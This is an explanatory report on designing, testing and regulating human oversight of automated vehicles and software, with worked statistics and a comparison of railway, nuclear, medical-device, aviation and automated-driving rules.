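Recording only around events works well for the vehicles' cameras but protects operators much less. Two operators share 20 requests an hour. If a camera saves six minutes around each request, that is 120 minutes of video an hour, enough to cover both operators' entire working time if the clips don't overlap.

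The company could instead keep operator video only when a handover fails. If one handover in 50 fails, it would keep about five recordings from the 240 requests a day, or about half an hour of video in total. The rest could stay encrypted for a few days, in case a complaint arrives, and then be deleted. An even less intrusive design would save only whether the operator's eyes were on the screen. But investigators couldn't check whether the camera's software had classified her gaze correctly, and an error might make her look careless.

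Aviation protects crews mainly by limiting how people use the recordings. In the United States, the NTSB may publish a transcript of the relevant parts of a cockpit recording but not the sound, and the FAA may not use a recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. The delivery company could adopt similar limits by storing operators' names separately from their records and banning the use of the video to assess performance. It can't promise complete secrecy, because a court might order it to hand over the video after a death.

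The records also include people who don't work for the company, such as pedestrians filmed by street cameras and customers whose payments appear in the refund agent's log. For most purposes, the company can blur faces and replace account numbers with codes. But blurring the only copy of a video may destroy evidence of which way a pedestrian was looking before she stepped into the road. After a serious incident, the company can preserve that evidence by keeping an unblurred copy that only investigators can open, though this gives the pedestrian somewhat less privacy.

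## Testing the system with the people who will operate it

Before the vehicles enter service, the delivery company can stage faults while operators use the complete system. It can then find many of the problems that recordings would reveal only after something had gone wrong.

### Why separate tests are not enough

Testing the machine and the operator separately misses failures in how they interact. Vehicle 17 requested help on time, but another window hid the request for 12 seconds. The operator responded within five seconds of seeing it. Both the vehicle and the operator would have passed separate tests.

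The company also can't calculate how well the operators and software will perform together from their separate results. In the earlier example of 1,000 past requests, the software alone got 60 wrong and operators alone got 100 wrong. If their errors were independent and each could correct the other's, only 6 wrong answers would remain (0.06 × 0.10 × 1,000). But operators who saw the software's suggestions got 75 wrong, so they must have overruled at least 15 correct suggestions.

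Machines with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The first system therefore needed 96 more reviews per 1,000 tasks, which a buyer would not have expected from the accuracy scores alone.

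### From task analysis to the final trial

Testing starts with a task analysis. The company lists everything the operator does, the information she needs, the mistakes she could make and the harm they could cause. For a remote takeover, the list includes noticing the request, finding out why the vehicle needs help, checking for cyclists and confirming who is steering. An expert who had no part in the design can then check the plans for missing information.

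Experts are poor judges of what other people will notice. Billman, Mumaw and Feary (2019), in *Best Practices for Evaluating Flight Deck Interfaces for Transport Category Aircraft*, warn that people, even radiologists and pilots, can look directly at something and miss it if they aren't looking for it. They recommend trials with real tasks as soon as there is something to test.

An early trial can be very cheap. The company might show ten people a picture of the operator's screen for three seconds and ask who is steering the vehicle. They don't need to be trained operators for such a simple question. If several answer wrongly, the designer changes the screen and asks ten other people. The same change would cost far more after the company had written the software and trained its staff.

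Next, operators work in a simulator, where the company can safely stage dangerous and unusual combinations of events, such as a lost radio link during a handover. Road tests come too late and cover too few situations to be good at finding problems with operators' attention. They are better used to confirm that the simulator had the right video delay and braking distances.

The final trial uses the finished design. In 2016 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommended that such trials include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Participants should perform every critical task, where a mistake could cause serious harm, and the manufacturer should define success for each task beforehand. They should get the same training as real users, then wait an hour to several days before the trial, because people forget. The FDA's revised edition, *Applying Human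 Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), appeared in August and leaves the expectations for these trials essentially unchanged, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a note by the consultancy Emergo by UL.

Test participants should resemble the people who will operate the system. Billman and colleagues exclude test pilots because their exceptional skill can compensate for a bad design. The FDA advises manufacturers not to test with their own employees unless all the users are employees, as they are in the delivery centre. The company should still exclude anyone who helped design the screens, and include new operators and those who work at night.

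The staged faults have to be realistic too. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the sensor failure and the warnings it triggered. For the delivery company, a realistic network failure would stop several vehicles at once and delay the video from the others.

After the tasks, the experimenters interview the participants, which can reveal problems that an error count would miss. FDA gives a hypothetical example in which three people start to purge an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient, and two others make no mistake but say that the same menu confused them.

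### Measuring workload and awareness

The most common workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly she thinks she performed. In the original version, she also compares the six in pairs and chooses which of each pair contributed more to her workload. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times she chooses an item becomes its weight:

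workload = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

| | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 |
| Poor performance | 40 | 2 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Frustration | 60 | 1 |

These answers give a workload of 75. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which is 58 here, so the company can compare only scores it calculated the same way. No score marks the point where work becomes unsafe. The operator also answers from memory, and a single rating for a whole shift can hide five minutes of overload. The company should therefore ask her to rate short periods and compare her ratings with her errors and delays.

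Freeze-and-ask tests measure situation awareness. In the best known, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the simulation without warning, hides the screens and asks questions such as "Is there a cyclist behind the vehicle?" or "What will the vehicle do next?" The interruption can disturb the task, and operators may memorise whatever they expect to be asked about. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions while the task continues and times the answers. This avoids the freeze but gives the operator an additional task.

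Lucky guesses inflate the scores on both tests. If each question has four possible answers and people who don't know choose at random, a score of 70% means that they knew:

(0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 60%

Experienced operators guess better than chance because they know what usually happens. Billman and colleagues therefore suggest using test situations with unusual elements that are hard to predict.

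Eye tracking can't replace the questions. It records where the operator looked, but she may have looked at the cyclist without noticing him.

Some tests measure awareness by whether the operator takes the right action, but an operator may notice a change and not know how to respond. Billman and colleagues cite a study of pilots' awareness of autopilot modes that Mumaw and others reported in 2000. Twenty airline pilots each flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about an hour while the researchers staged events that changed what the automation was doing. The pilots often failed to notice changes of mode, but when the researchers tested their knowledge afterwards, a notable number didn't know what they should have done. Without those questions, the researchers couldn't have told whether a pilot who did nothing had missed the change or hadn't known how to respond. A clearer display would help only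 with missed changes.

### Measuring interventions, takeovers and records

When the operator's role is to correct the software, the company has to count both missed and false interventions. An operator who rejects every suggestion will catch every error but make the software useless. Suppose the company mixes 40 wrong suggestions with 360 correct ones:

| | Wrong suggestions caught | Correct suggestions rejected |
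|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 30 of 40 (75%) | 18 of 360 (5%) |
| Operator B | 36 of 40 (90%) | 54 of 360 (15%) |

Operator B seems better at finding errors, but she may just be more cautious. Signal detection theory separates ability from caution with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct suggestions rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Operator A's score is 0.67 − (−1.64) = 2.3, and operator B's is 1.28 − (−1.04) = 2.3. They distinguish good suggestions from bad ones equally well, and differ only in how readily they reject suggestions. The company can reduce operator A's misses by telling her to be more cautious, but she will then reject more correct suggestions. To reduce both kinds of mistake, it has to give her better information, more time or more training.

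Asking operators how sure they are doesn't replace such a count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

Takeover tests need limits for both response time and quality. Billman and colleagues point out that limiting slow responses, for example by requiring 95% of pilots to respond correctly within 120 seconds, can be more relevant than requiring an average of 60 seconds. To assess quality, the delivery company can measure how hard the operator brakes and how close she comes to other road users, and check whether she can answer questions about the scene.

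To test the recorder, the company stages an incident and gives the logs to an investigator who wasn't there. She uses them to answer the questions the recorder was designed to answer, such as who had control, and the company compares her account with an independent video of the trial. The company should repeat the test with incidents that have different causes, because an investigator who always blames the operator will sometimes be right by luck.

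### Pass criteria for the 40 vehicles

The company should set its pass criteria before the trial, when nobody yet knows which ones would be convenient. It could choose one for each principle:

| Principle | Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Limit information load | Replay a snowy afternoon with 36 requests an hour | Operators open 95% of requests within five minutes and answer as accurately as on a normal day |
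| Fail into a safe state | 300 simulated faults in varied conditions, with no operator response | The vehicle reaches the planned safe state every time, within the planned distance |
| Transfer control smoothly | 60 handovers before roadworks | Every vehicle gets through safely or stops in time, no more than three have to stop, and it is always clear who has control |
| Record enough to explain an incident | Ten staged incidents | The investigator answers every question correctly from the logs alone |

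The five-minute limit assumes that the vehicles are waiting somewhere safe. Under the queue model used earlier, two operators would open only about 39% of requests within five minutes at this rate, while three would open about 95%. Before running the trial, the company can therefore expect two operators to be too few.

### What the numbers can show

A small trial is good at revealing common errors. If a share p of people make a certain error, the chance that at least one of n participants makes it is:

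1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 15 participants, the company has a 79% chance of seeing at least once an error that one person in ten makes (1 − 0.9¹⁵), and a 54% chance for an error that one in twenty makes (1 − 0.95¹⁵). It would need 59 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer error.

FDA's minimum of 15 rests on a 2003 study in which Faulkner had 60 people use a computer program. A sample of 15 revealed 97% of the known problems on average, and at least 90%. This is much higher than 79%, presumably because most of the program's problems affected more than one user in ten. FDA warns that formulas like the one above assume every participant is equally likely to meet a given problem, which isn't true in practice. FDA also sees its trials mainly as a way to find errors and understand their causes, and doesn't set a numerical error rate that devices must meet.

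Showing that failures are rare takes far more trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent handovers without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Handovers without a failure | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
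| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers, 3 ÷ n gives nearly the same answer. Sixty handovers without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%, which would mean one failure every ten hours at two handovers an hour. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 handovers to support the same 5% limit. Ten staged incidents with perfect logs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the logging test can reveal missing data but can't prove that the recorder is reliable.

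The calculation also assumes the handovers are independent. If 15 operators do four each, a slow operator may be slow all four times. A rough correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of handovers per person and r is how strongly one person's results are correlated, from 0 to 1. With r = 0.3, the 60 handovers count as only 60 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 32 independent ones, and the true failure rate could be about 9%.

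The company can't realistically stage 3,000 handovers with people, but it can simulate the automatic stop that many times. This is another reason to rely mainly on the automatic stop in an emergency.

### Faults that operators don't expect

Trials tend to overstate how vigilant operators will be at work, because attention depends heavily on expectation and participants know that something will go wrong. They may face ten faults in an hour, whereas an operator at work may wait weeks for one. They are also not at the end of a dull night shift, as an operator may be.

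Billman and colleagues note that people may respond very differently to an event they have already seen. An experimenter can therefore surprise each operator with a particular event only once, so 15 operators provide 15 measurements of how people handle that surprise, however long the trial lasts.

Testing operators with unannounced faults during ordinary work gives a more realistic result. Airport security systems, for example, insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and notify the screener afterwards. The delivery company could do the same with one of its 240 requests a day. While a vehicle is stationary, the screen would recommend a manoeuvre into oncoming traffic. If the operator approved it, the software would block the command and display a message that it was a test. If operators caught 80 of 100 such errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between 72%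 and 88%.

The company should tell operators that it sometimes plants errors in the software's suggestions, but not when, and it shouldn't punish them for missing one. It should also stop the tests during real emergencies. Planted errors have to look like the software's own mistakes, since an absurd suggestion would be too easy to catch. Even then, planting them makes errors slightly more common, which may keep operators more alert. That would improve safety but make the tests a less accurate measure of how well operators catch errors normally.

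Some problems appear only once a system is in use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers of AI agents can't list every possible sequence of actions in advance, so testing before deployment can't cover them all. Gaube and colleagues add that some signs of trouble show up only across many cases. For example, the delivery company might see that operators are approving suggestions a little faster each month.

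Service records can also show who catches which errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted who introduced and who caught each error in three experiments run by a person and several AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by one group of agents. Other agents could catch an error before the person did, so these percentages don't show that the person was careless. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A count like this can include only errors that someone eventually noticed.

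To look for errors the operators missed, the company can have a second person check a random sample of requests, including those where the operator agreed with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing cases of agreement in this way to detect rubber-stamping. Suppose the operators caught 30 errors in the sample, and an auditor who didn't see their answers caught 40, including 20 of the same ones. The auditor caught two thirds of the operators' 30, so if she also caught two thirds of all the errors, there were 40 ÷ (2/3) = 60. Together they caught 50, so both missed about ten. The real number is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one person to spot is usually hard for another.

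### When an update needs a new trial

A trial's results apply to the version the participants used. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) gives examples of how much evidence a manufacturer should submit after a change. If software becomes better at detecting lesions in the digestive tract and its interface stays the same, a short summary is enough. If an infusion pump's black-and-white programming screen becomes a colour touchscreen, FDA expects a full study with users. The guidance's categories determine what the manufacturer sends to FDA, not what it should test.

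When operators have to catch a model's errors, a new model needs a trial with them even if the screen hasn't changed. Suppose the old model makes 60 errors in 1,000 requests and operators catch 45, leaving 15. The new model makes only 30 errors in 1,000 requests, but they look more plausible and operators catch only 12, leaving 18. The system is then less safe, even though the new model makes half as many errors.

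The delivery company should therefore repeat the relevant part of the trial if an update changes:

- what the operator sees or has to do
- how often the vehicles request help, or how much time they give her
- which kinds of error she has to catch
- how a vehicle behaves after a fault or when nobody responds
- what the system records

To see what an update changes, the company can run the old and new versions on the same recorded requests and compare their errors and calls for help. If only the kinds of error have changed, it can test error detection again without repeating the braking tests. Correcting a street name on the map would need no new trial. For any larger update, the company could start with a few vehicles and keep the old version ready, because recorded requests can't show how operators will react to the new one.

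The company can make this comparison only if it knows that the model has changed. If it rents the model from a developer who can replace it without notice, it needs either a version that will not change or a warning early enough to run the tests.

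## How safety regulators already write these principles into rules

The delivery company wrote its own pass criteria, so it could also lower them after a bad trial. Companies that build train controls, reactors, medical devices, aircraft or automated cars have less freedom, because regulators set some of their criteria and often check the product before anyone may use it.

### Design, performance and process

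A regulator that wants remote operators to notice takeover requests could write a design rule, a performance rule or a process rule. A design rule would prescribe the equipment, for example by requiring the request to appear at the top of the screen. A performance rule would prescribe a result, such as 95% of operators opening the request within five seconds. A process rule would prescribe the company's work, such as analysing how an operator might miss a request, testing the screen with 15 operators and keeping the results.

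An inspector can check compliance with the design rule in a minute, but the rule protects only against problems its writers thought of. Vehicle 17's request opened silently behind another window, and a rule about its position on the screen wouldn't have helped. Testing under the performance rule would have exposed the fault if the test had included two requests at once. The process rule would have caught it only if the company's analysts had thought of overlapping windows or the regulator's staff had noticed the omission.

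Crootof and colleagues describe three models from US law. The railway regulator writes detailed requirements into the regulation. The nuclear regulator enacts a short duty and puts the detail in long guidance documents, which its staff use to review licence applications. The medical-device regulator also combines a short duty with guidance, but keeps the guidance general because devices, users and surroundings vary more than control rooms do.

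Most regimes mix the three kinds of rule. They also differ in who has to prove compliance and who checks it.

| Regime | What it mainly fixes | Who must show compliance | Who checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US train control | Design, plus required analysis | Supplier and railway | Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), sometimes with an independent reviewer |
| US nuclear plants | Process, plus some required instruments | Licence applicant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
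| US medical devices | Process | Manufacturer | FDA, for devices that need its clearance or approval |
| US airliners | Performance | Applicant for design approval | FAA, or people it authorises |
| UN Regulation 157 (motorway automation) | Performance, with numerical limits | Vehicle manufacturer | National approval authority |
| New UN rules on automated driving | Process | Vehicle manufacturer | National approval authority, or nobody where manufacturers certify their own vehicles |
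| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Performance | Company responsible for how the vehicle drives | Transport secretary |

### Railways: Appendix E

Appendix E to Part 236 applies to several kinds of signalling and train control equipment, including positive train control, which stops a train automatically to prevent certain accidents. The official text is on eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

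To reduce information load, the designer must combine information to support the operator's decisions and present it in the form that takes the least time to understand and act on. The designer must also test decision aids to establish that they have a clear benefit, such as saving time. Operators should never have to remember more than three "chunks" of information at once. A group of displays may use no more than seven colours, and activating a safety-critical control must take more than one deliberate action.

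An inspector can count colours but can't easily tell whether a designer has "minimised" the load on operators, because the appendix sets no maximum load. The appendix also requires the system to warn operators before they need to act, but it sets no minimum warning time, so a designer who gave them two seconds could claim to have complied.

Under the feedback requirement, the system must promptly show the operator what the automation has done and why, and what effect her own actions have had. The display must also accurately represent the system's state, a requirement the valve light at Three Mile Island would have failed.

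Appendix E also addresses the out-of-the-loop problem. The system must require an operator to initiate action to operate the train, and to remain "in-the-loop" for "at least 30 minutes at a time". Crootof and colleagues treat this as a binding minimum. But the sentence is in a list of methods that designers "must consider", so a designer might argue that she considered it and chose another method.

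The appendix doesn't define the loop either. A train driver who presses a button every few minutes to prove she is awake is doing something, but she may not know what the automation is doing. According to Bainbridge, people stop attending effectively to an uneventful display after half an hour, which may be where the 30-minute figure comes from. If so, the rule uses the research oddly, because it sets a minimum time for involvement but no maximum for the passive watching between those periods. A driver could control the train for 30 minutes and then watch it for three hours.

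The provisions on independent review are easier to apply. When FRA orders an assessment under Appendix F, the reviewer takes no part in the design work, can demand any document and inspects a random selection of safety-critical software modules. The reviewer's report must reach the railway before installation testing begins and must list any documents requested but not received, which makes it harder for a supplier to hide a weak analysis by withholding it.

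### Nuclear power: a short duty and long guidance

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required certain applicants to submit a control room design that "reflects state-of-the-art human factor principles". They must submit it before committing to build the panels, while changes are still fairly cheap.

The same section of the NRC's regulations, 10 CFR 50.34(f), requires control rooms to have a direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open. It also requires instruments that show unambiguously when the core isn't getting enough cooling. A separate design criterion requires the system that shuts down the reactor to fail into a safe state, or another state the applicant has shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or becomes disconnected.

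Two guidance documents contain the detail. NUREG-0700 covers the interface. Its 2020 edition, which Crootof and colleagues count at 563 pages, includes a section on automation with guidelines for displays, alerts and the division of work. NUREG-0711 sets out a process with twelve elements, which begins with planning and a review of past operating experience, continues through task analysis and staffing to tests of the complete control room with operating crews, and ends with monitoring after the plant opens.

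Neither guidance document is law, so an applicant can depart from the guidance if it persuades the NRC that its alternative is acceptable. The phrase "state-of-the-art" lets the standard rise without a new regulation. But this flexibility means an applicant can't tell from the regulation alone whether its design will pass.

### Medical devices: proof from users

The FDA's binding rules on human factors are just as brief. For certain moderate-risk devices, such as machines that compress the chest during resuscitation, the manufacturer must show through human-factors testing that the design and labelling are sufficient for the intended users.

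FDA's revised guidance explains how to provide this evidence. It says an interface should be logical and intuitive but, unlike Appendix E, does not specify a number of colours or positions on the screen. According to Crootof and colleagues, the guidance puts more emphasis on where people will use the device. The room may be dark, noisy or filled with several models of the same device, or the device may be shaking in a moving vehicle.

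This approach suits a regulator that reviews both infusion pumps and software for reading scans. Manufacturers have to find out what their own users get wrong. But FDA sets no maximum error rate, so its reviewers have to judge whether the remaining errors are acceptable, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree.

### Aviation: designing for crew error

The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) added section 25.1302 to the US design standards for airliners, matching requirements Europe had adopted in 2006. The FAA cited accident analyses in which crew performance and error were significant factors in most accidents. It noted that even trained, alert crews make errors, and that flight deck design can affect how often they make them and what the consequences are. Existing rules didn't explicitly cover the effect of design on crew error.

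Under section 25.1302, the applicant must show that trained crews can safely perform every task the equipment is intended for. Controls and information must be clear, and accessible in a way that suits the urgency, frequency and duration of each task. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. This last requirement does not cover errors that result from malice, recklessness or duress, or errors of skill in flying by hand.

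Manufacturers objected to an FAA example in which a crew ignores a valid alert because they mistake it for a nuisance alert. The FAA called this an intentional error that the design has to help the crew manage. Cessna thought the FAA should focus on reducing nuisance alerts. The FAA replied that another section already required this, and that frequent nuisance alerts may be the design deficiency that leads crews to ignore valid ones.

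The pilots' union ALPA wanted the rule to favour designs that keep crews actively involved, so that they would detect failures sooner. The FAA refused to require this for all systems because it could add significantly to the crew's workload. The railway regulator had already accepted almost the same argument as ALPA's, writing that operators must have active functions to perform. Both positions are defensible, since a train driver on an empty line may have little to do, while a crew landing in bad weather is already busy.

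Other sections of the same design standards cover the remaining principles. Section 25.1309 doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Section 25.1329 requires bumpless transfer by limiting how much the flight path may change when an autopilot disengages. It also requires a disengagement warning distinct from all others in the cockpit. Separate rules cover flight data and cockpit voice recorders.

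### UN Regulation 157: all four principles in one text

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-like roads while the driver does something else. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. Unlike the US rules, the regulation sets requirements under all four principles in one binding document.

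**Information load.** The car must show clearly whether the system is on. When the car issues a transition demand, it must suspend any film or other entertainment on its own screens. But it can't switch off the driver's phone, and holding a phone also slows takeovers.

**Transfer of control.** The car monitors whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and head movements. If the driver seems unavailable, the car gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. The demand must become more insistent within four seconds, with a vibration or similar signal if the car is moving. The system keeps driving in the meantime.

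**Safe failure.** If the driver doesn't respond to a demand to take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the demand. It slows to a stop with its hazard lights on, generally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once.

A data store must record the time of each activation, takeover, transition demand, emergency manoeuvre and detected collision. It must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates with six months of use.

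The requirements support one another. When the car knows about a limit in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. The minimum distance is:

speed × 10 seconds + speed² ÷ (2 × 4)

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 metres | 35 metres | about 200 metres |
| 130 km/h | 361 metres | 163 metres | about 525 metres |

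Ten seconds would be too short for roughly one takeover in ten under the assumptions used earlier for the delivery vehicles. Regulation 157 can allow this because the car doesn't depend on the driver to stop. But a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard for the traffic behind it.

The data store has a narrower purpose than an accident investigator's recorder. It can show whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment, but it need not show what the car detected or where the driver was looking. The regulation also wasn't written for operators in a remote centre, so the delivery company could use its timings but would have to add the time an operator needs to get to know an unfamiliar street.

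### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum voted on identical rules separately under two agreements, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Members of the first agreement, from 1958, accept one another's vehicle approvals. The second, from 1998, includes the United States, Canada and China but has no such arrangement.

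Neither vote put the rules into force everywhere. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of draft Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, which means at least 13, object by the end of January 2027. The news agency WAM reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but that can't be right for Regulation 185. Countries that voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement have to put them through their own law-making process, and the rules become binding there only if they are adopted.

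According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human driver's. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system for the product's whole life, use credible test methods and continuously monitor vehicles on the road. Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data.

The new regime centres on the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) confirm that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Regulation 157 could set numerical requirements because the cars it covers stay on one kind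 of road. A system that also has to handle roadworks, cyclists and unlit junctions would meet more situations than any fixed list of tests could cover.

Regulators do specify some details numerically. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May proposal to require recording images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. The working party adopted a revised version. The proposed recording window would have missed the takeover request in vehicle 17's accident, as would a car's 20-second recorder.

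Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety council have proposed that the vehicle fall back to a minimal risk condition when there is too little time to transfer control to a person, GlobalAutoRegs reports. They would also replace the requirement that the user touch the steering wheel with a requirement that the user be physically able to operate the controls. On 5 October 2026 the UK submitted initial ideas for approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. This would divide responsibility between companies, so the approval would have to make clear who is responsible for the handover.

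The new rules don't cover driver assistance, in which a person must keep watching the road, but UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) does. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives the EU its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. The delivery company might not fit neatly under any of these rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that expert groups reviewing the older UN regulations thought delivery robots might need a vehicle category of their own.

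### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In the UK, an Act of Parliament requires the transport secretary to be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before it may do so on British roads. The government must also publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The Act requires that a user be able to perceive a transition demand and have enough time to take control. The vehicle must continue to drive safely and legally in the meantime, and must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Until the time runs out, the user is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. This removes the incentive to switch the automation off just before a crash so that the driver is blamed.

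A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and can commit an offence by withholding safety information or giving false information. A licensed operator has to oversee any journey where nobody on board is in charge, as in the delivery vehicles. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame, much as aviation investigators do.

Much of this depends on regulations that ministers must write later, including the rules on data. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, after small pilots starting in 2026.

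### The regimes and the four principles

| Regime | Information load | Safe failure | Transfer of control | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train control | Detailed design rules | Must remain safe after a single hardware failure | Advance warning, but no set time | Locomotive event recorders, under a separate rule |
| Nuclear plants | General duty with detailed guidance | Explicit for the reactor protection system | Guidance on automation | Required instruments and incident reports |
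| Medical devices | General guidance and trials with users | Depends on the device's risk analysis | Depends on the device's risk analysis | Incident reports, but no general recorder rule |
| Airliners | Clear information and few nuisance alerts | No single failure may cause a catastrophe | Limited change of flight path and a distinct warning | Flight data and voice recorders |
| UN Regulation 157 | Clear status; entertainment stops at the demand | Automatic stop | Normally at least ten seconds before the stop begins | Times of key events |
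| New UN rules | Largely left to the safety case | Fallback to a minimal risk condition | Rules on the user's readiness, with changes proposed | Mandatory data storage |
| UK Act | Left to later rules | Vehicle must cope if the user doesn't respond | Perceptible demand and enough time | Left to later rules |

Regulators treat information load least consistently. Appendix E covers it at length, while the newer driving rules cover it much less, perhaps because they were written for a passenger who has nothing to do until the car signals her to take over. Remote operators who oversee dozens of vehicles need rules closer to those for railways or nuclear plants.

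### Have the rules improved safety?

There is little direct evidence that these rules have improved safety. The FAA claimed no additional safety benefit for section 25.1302 because manufacturers already met the European version or intended to. It said that complying with the European rule makes crew errors less likely and easier to recover from, but gave no measurements.

Measuring the effect would be hard. Garmin, which makes cockpit equipment, told the FAA that few entirely new aircraft had gone through certification since 2006, and that very few applicants had truly complied with the European rule. Fatal airliner accidents are so rare that comparing a few new designs with older ones would show little. Pilot training, weather radar and maintenance also improved over the same period.

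The US nuclear industry has had no core meltdown at a power plant since Three Mile Island, which seems more impressive than it is as evidence. In round figures, US power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years before the accident and 4,500 since. If the risk had never changed, and there was going to be exactly one such accident in those 5,000 reactor-years, it would have fallen within the first 500 with a probability of:

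500 ÷ 5,000 = 10%

A pattern with a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck is weak evidence that the plants became safer. Even if they did, the control-room rule was only one of many reforms to training, procedures and equipment that followed the accident.

Manufacturers have sold only a few models with a system approved under UN Regulation 157, far too few to compare fatal accident rates. The new UN rules and the main provisions of the UK Act have no track record. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

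The case for these rules therefore rests on inference. Experiments and investigations show that particular practices help, such as indicating a valve's real position or giving a driver more time. A rule improves safety if it makes companies adopt such a practice they otherwise wouldn't, and if the practice works as well in service as it did in the study. The inference takes far fewer steps for a required instrument, since an inspector can see whether it is there, than for a duty to "consider" human factors.

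### What each kind of rule costs

Detailed rules become outdated. Appendix E still requires displays to comply with a workstation standard from 1988, although NIST's *Human Factors Engineering of Computer Workstations*, an entry in a US government database of standards, lists an edition from 2007. The appendix also tells designers to avoid full QWERTY keyboards for data entry, which may have been good advice for a locomotive cab but would be strange in a remote control centre. Many of the UN's vehicle rules were outdated too because they assumed that a vehicle had a driver and ordinary controls. The expert groups had to prepare 92 amendments to 88 regulations before the rules could cover automated vehicles.

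General duties last longer, but they need a regulator with enough experts to apply them. Cessna warned that the FAA had little experience with criteria as subjective as those in section 25.1302, and that its offices might reach different conclusions. The FAA answered that such differences arise when there are no criteria at all, and that its guidance would reduce them. Cessna also expected delays while applicants waited for one of the agency's few human-factors specialists. The FAA admitted that it couldn't fully delegate these decisions until outside engineers had gained experience.

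Another problem with process rules is that a company can produce excellent documents about an unsafe product. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. Regulators that rely on safety cases therefore need staff who look for what those cases leave out. The UN working groups are writing guidance to help authorities interpret the new rules, but it can't replace that skill.

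Checking before use delays improvements as well as mistakes. Suppose an update to the delivery vehicles' software would prevent two serious incidents a year, and approval takes three months. The delay would allow half an incident on average. Suppose also that one update in 20 is faulty and would cause ten incidents before the company withdrew it. If the review catches every faulty update, it prevents an average of half an incident per update, about as many as the delay allows. A slower or less thorough review would do more harm than good, but a much longer wait would be justified for changes that could kill many people at once.

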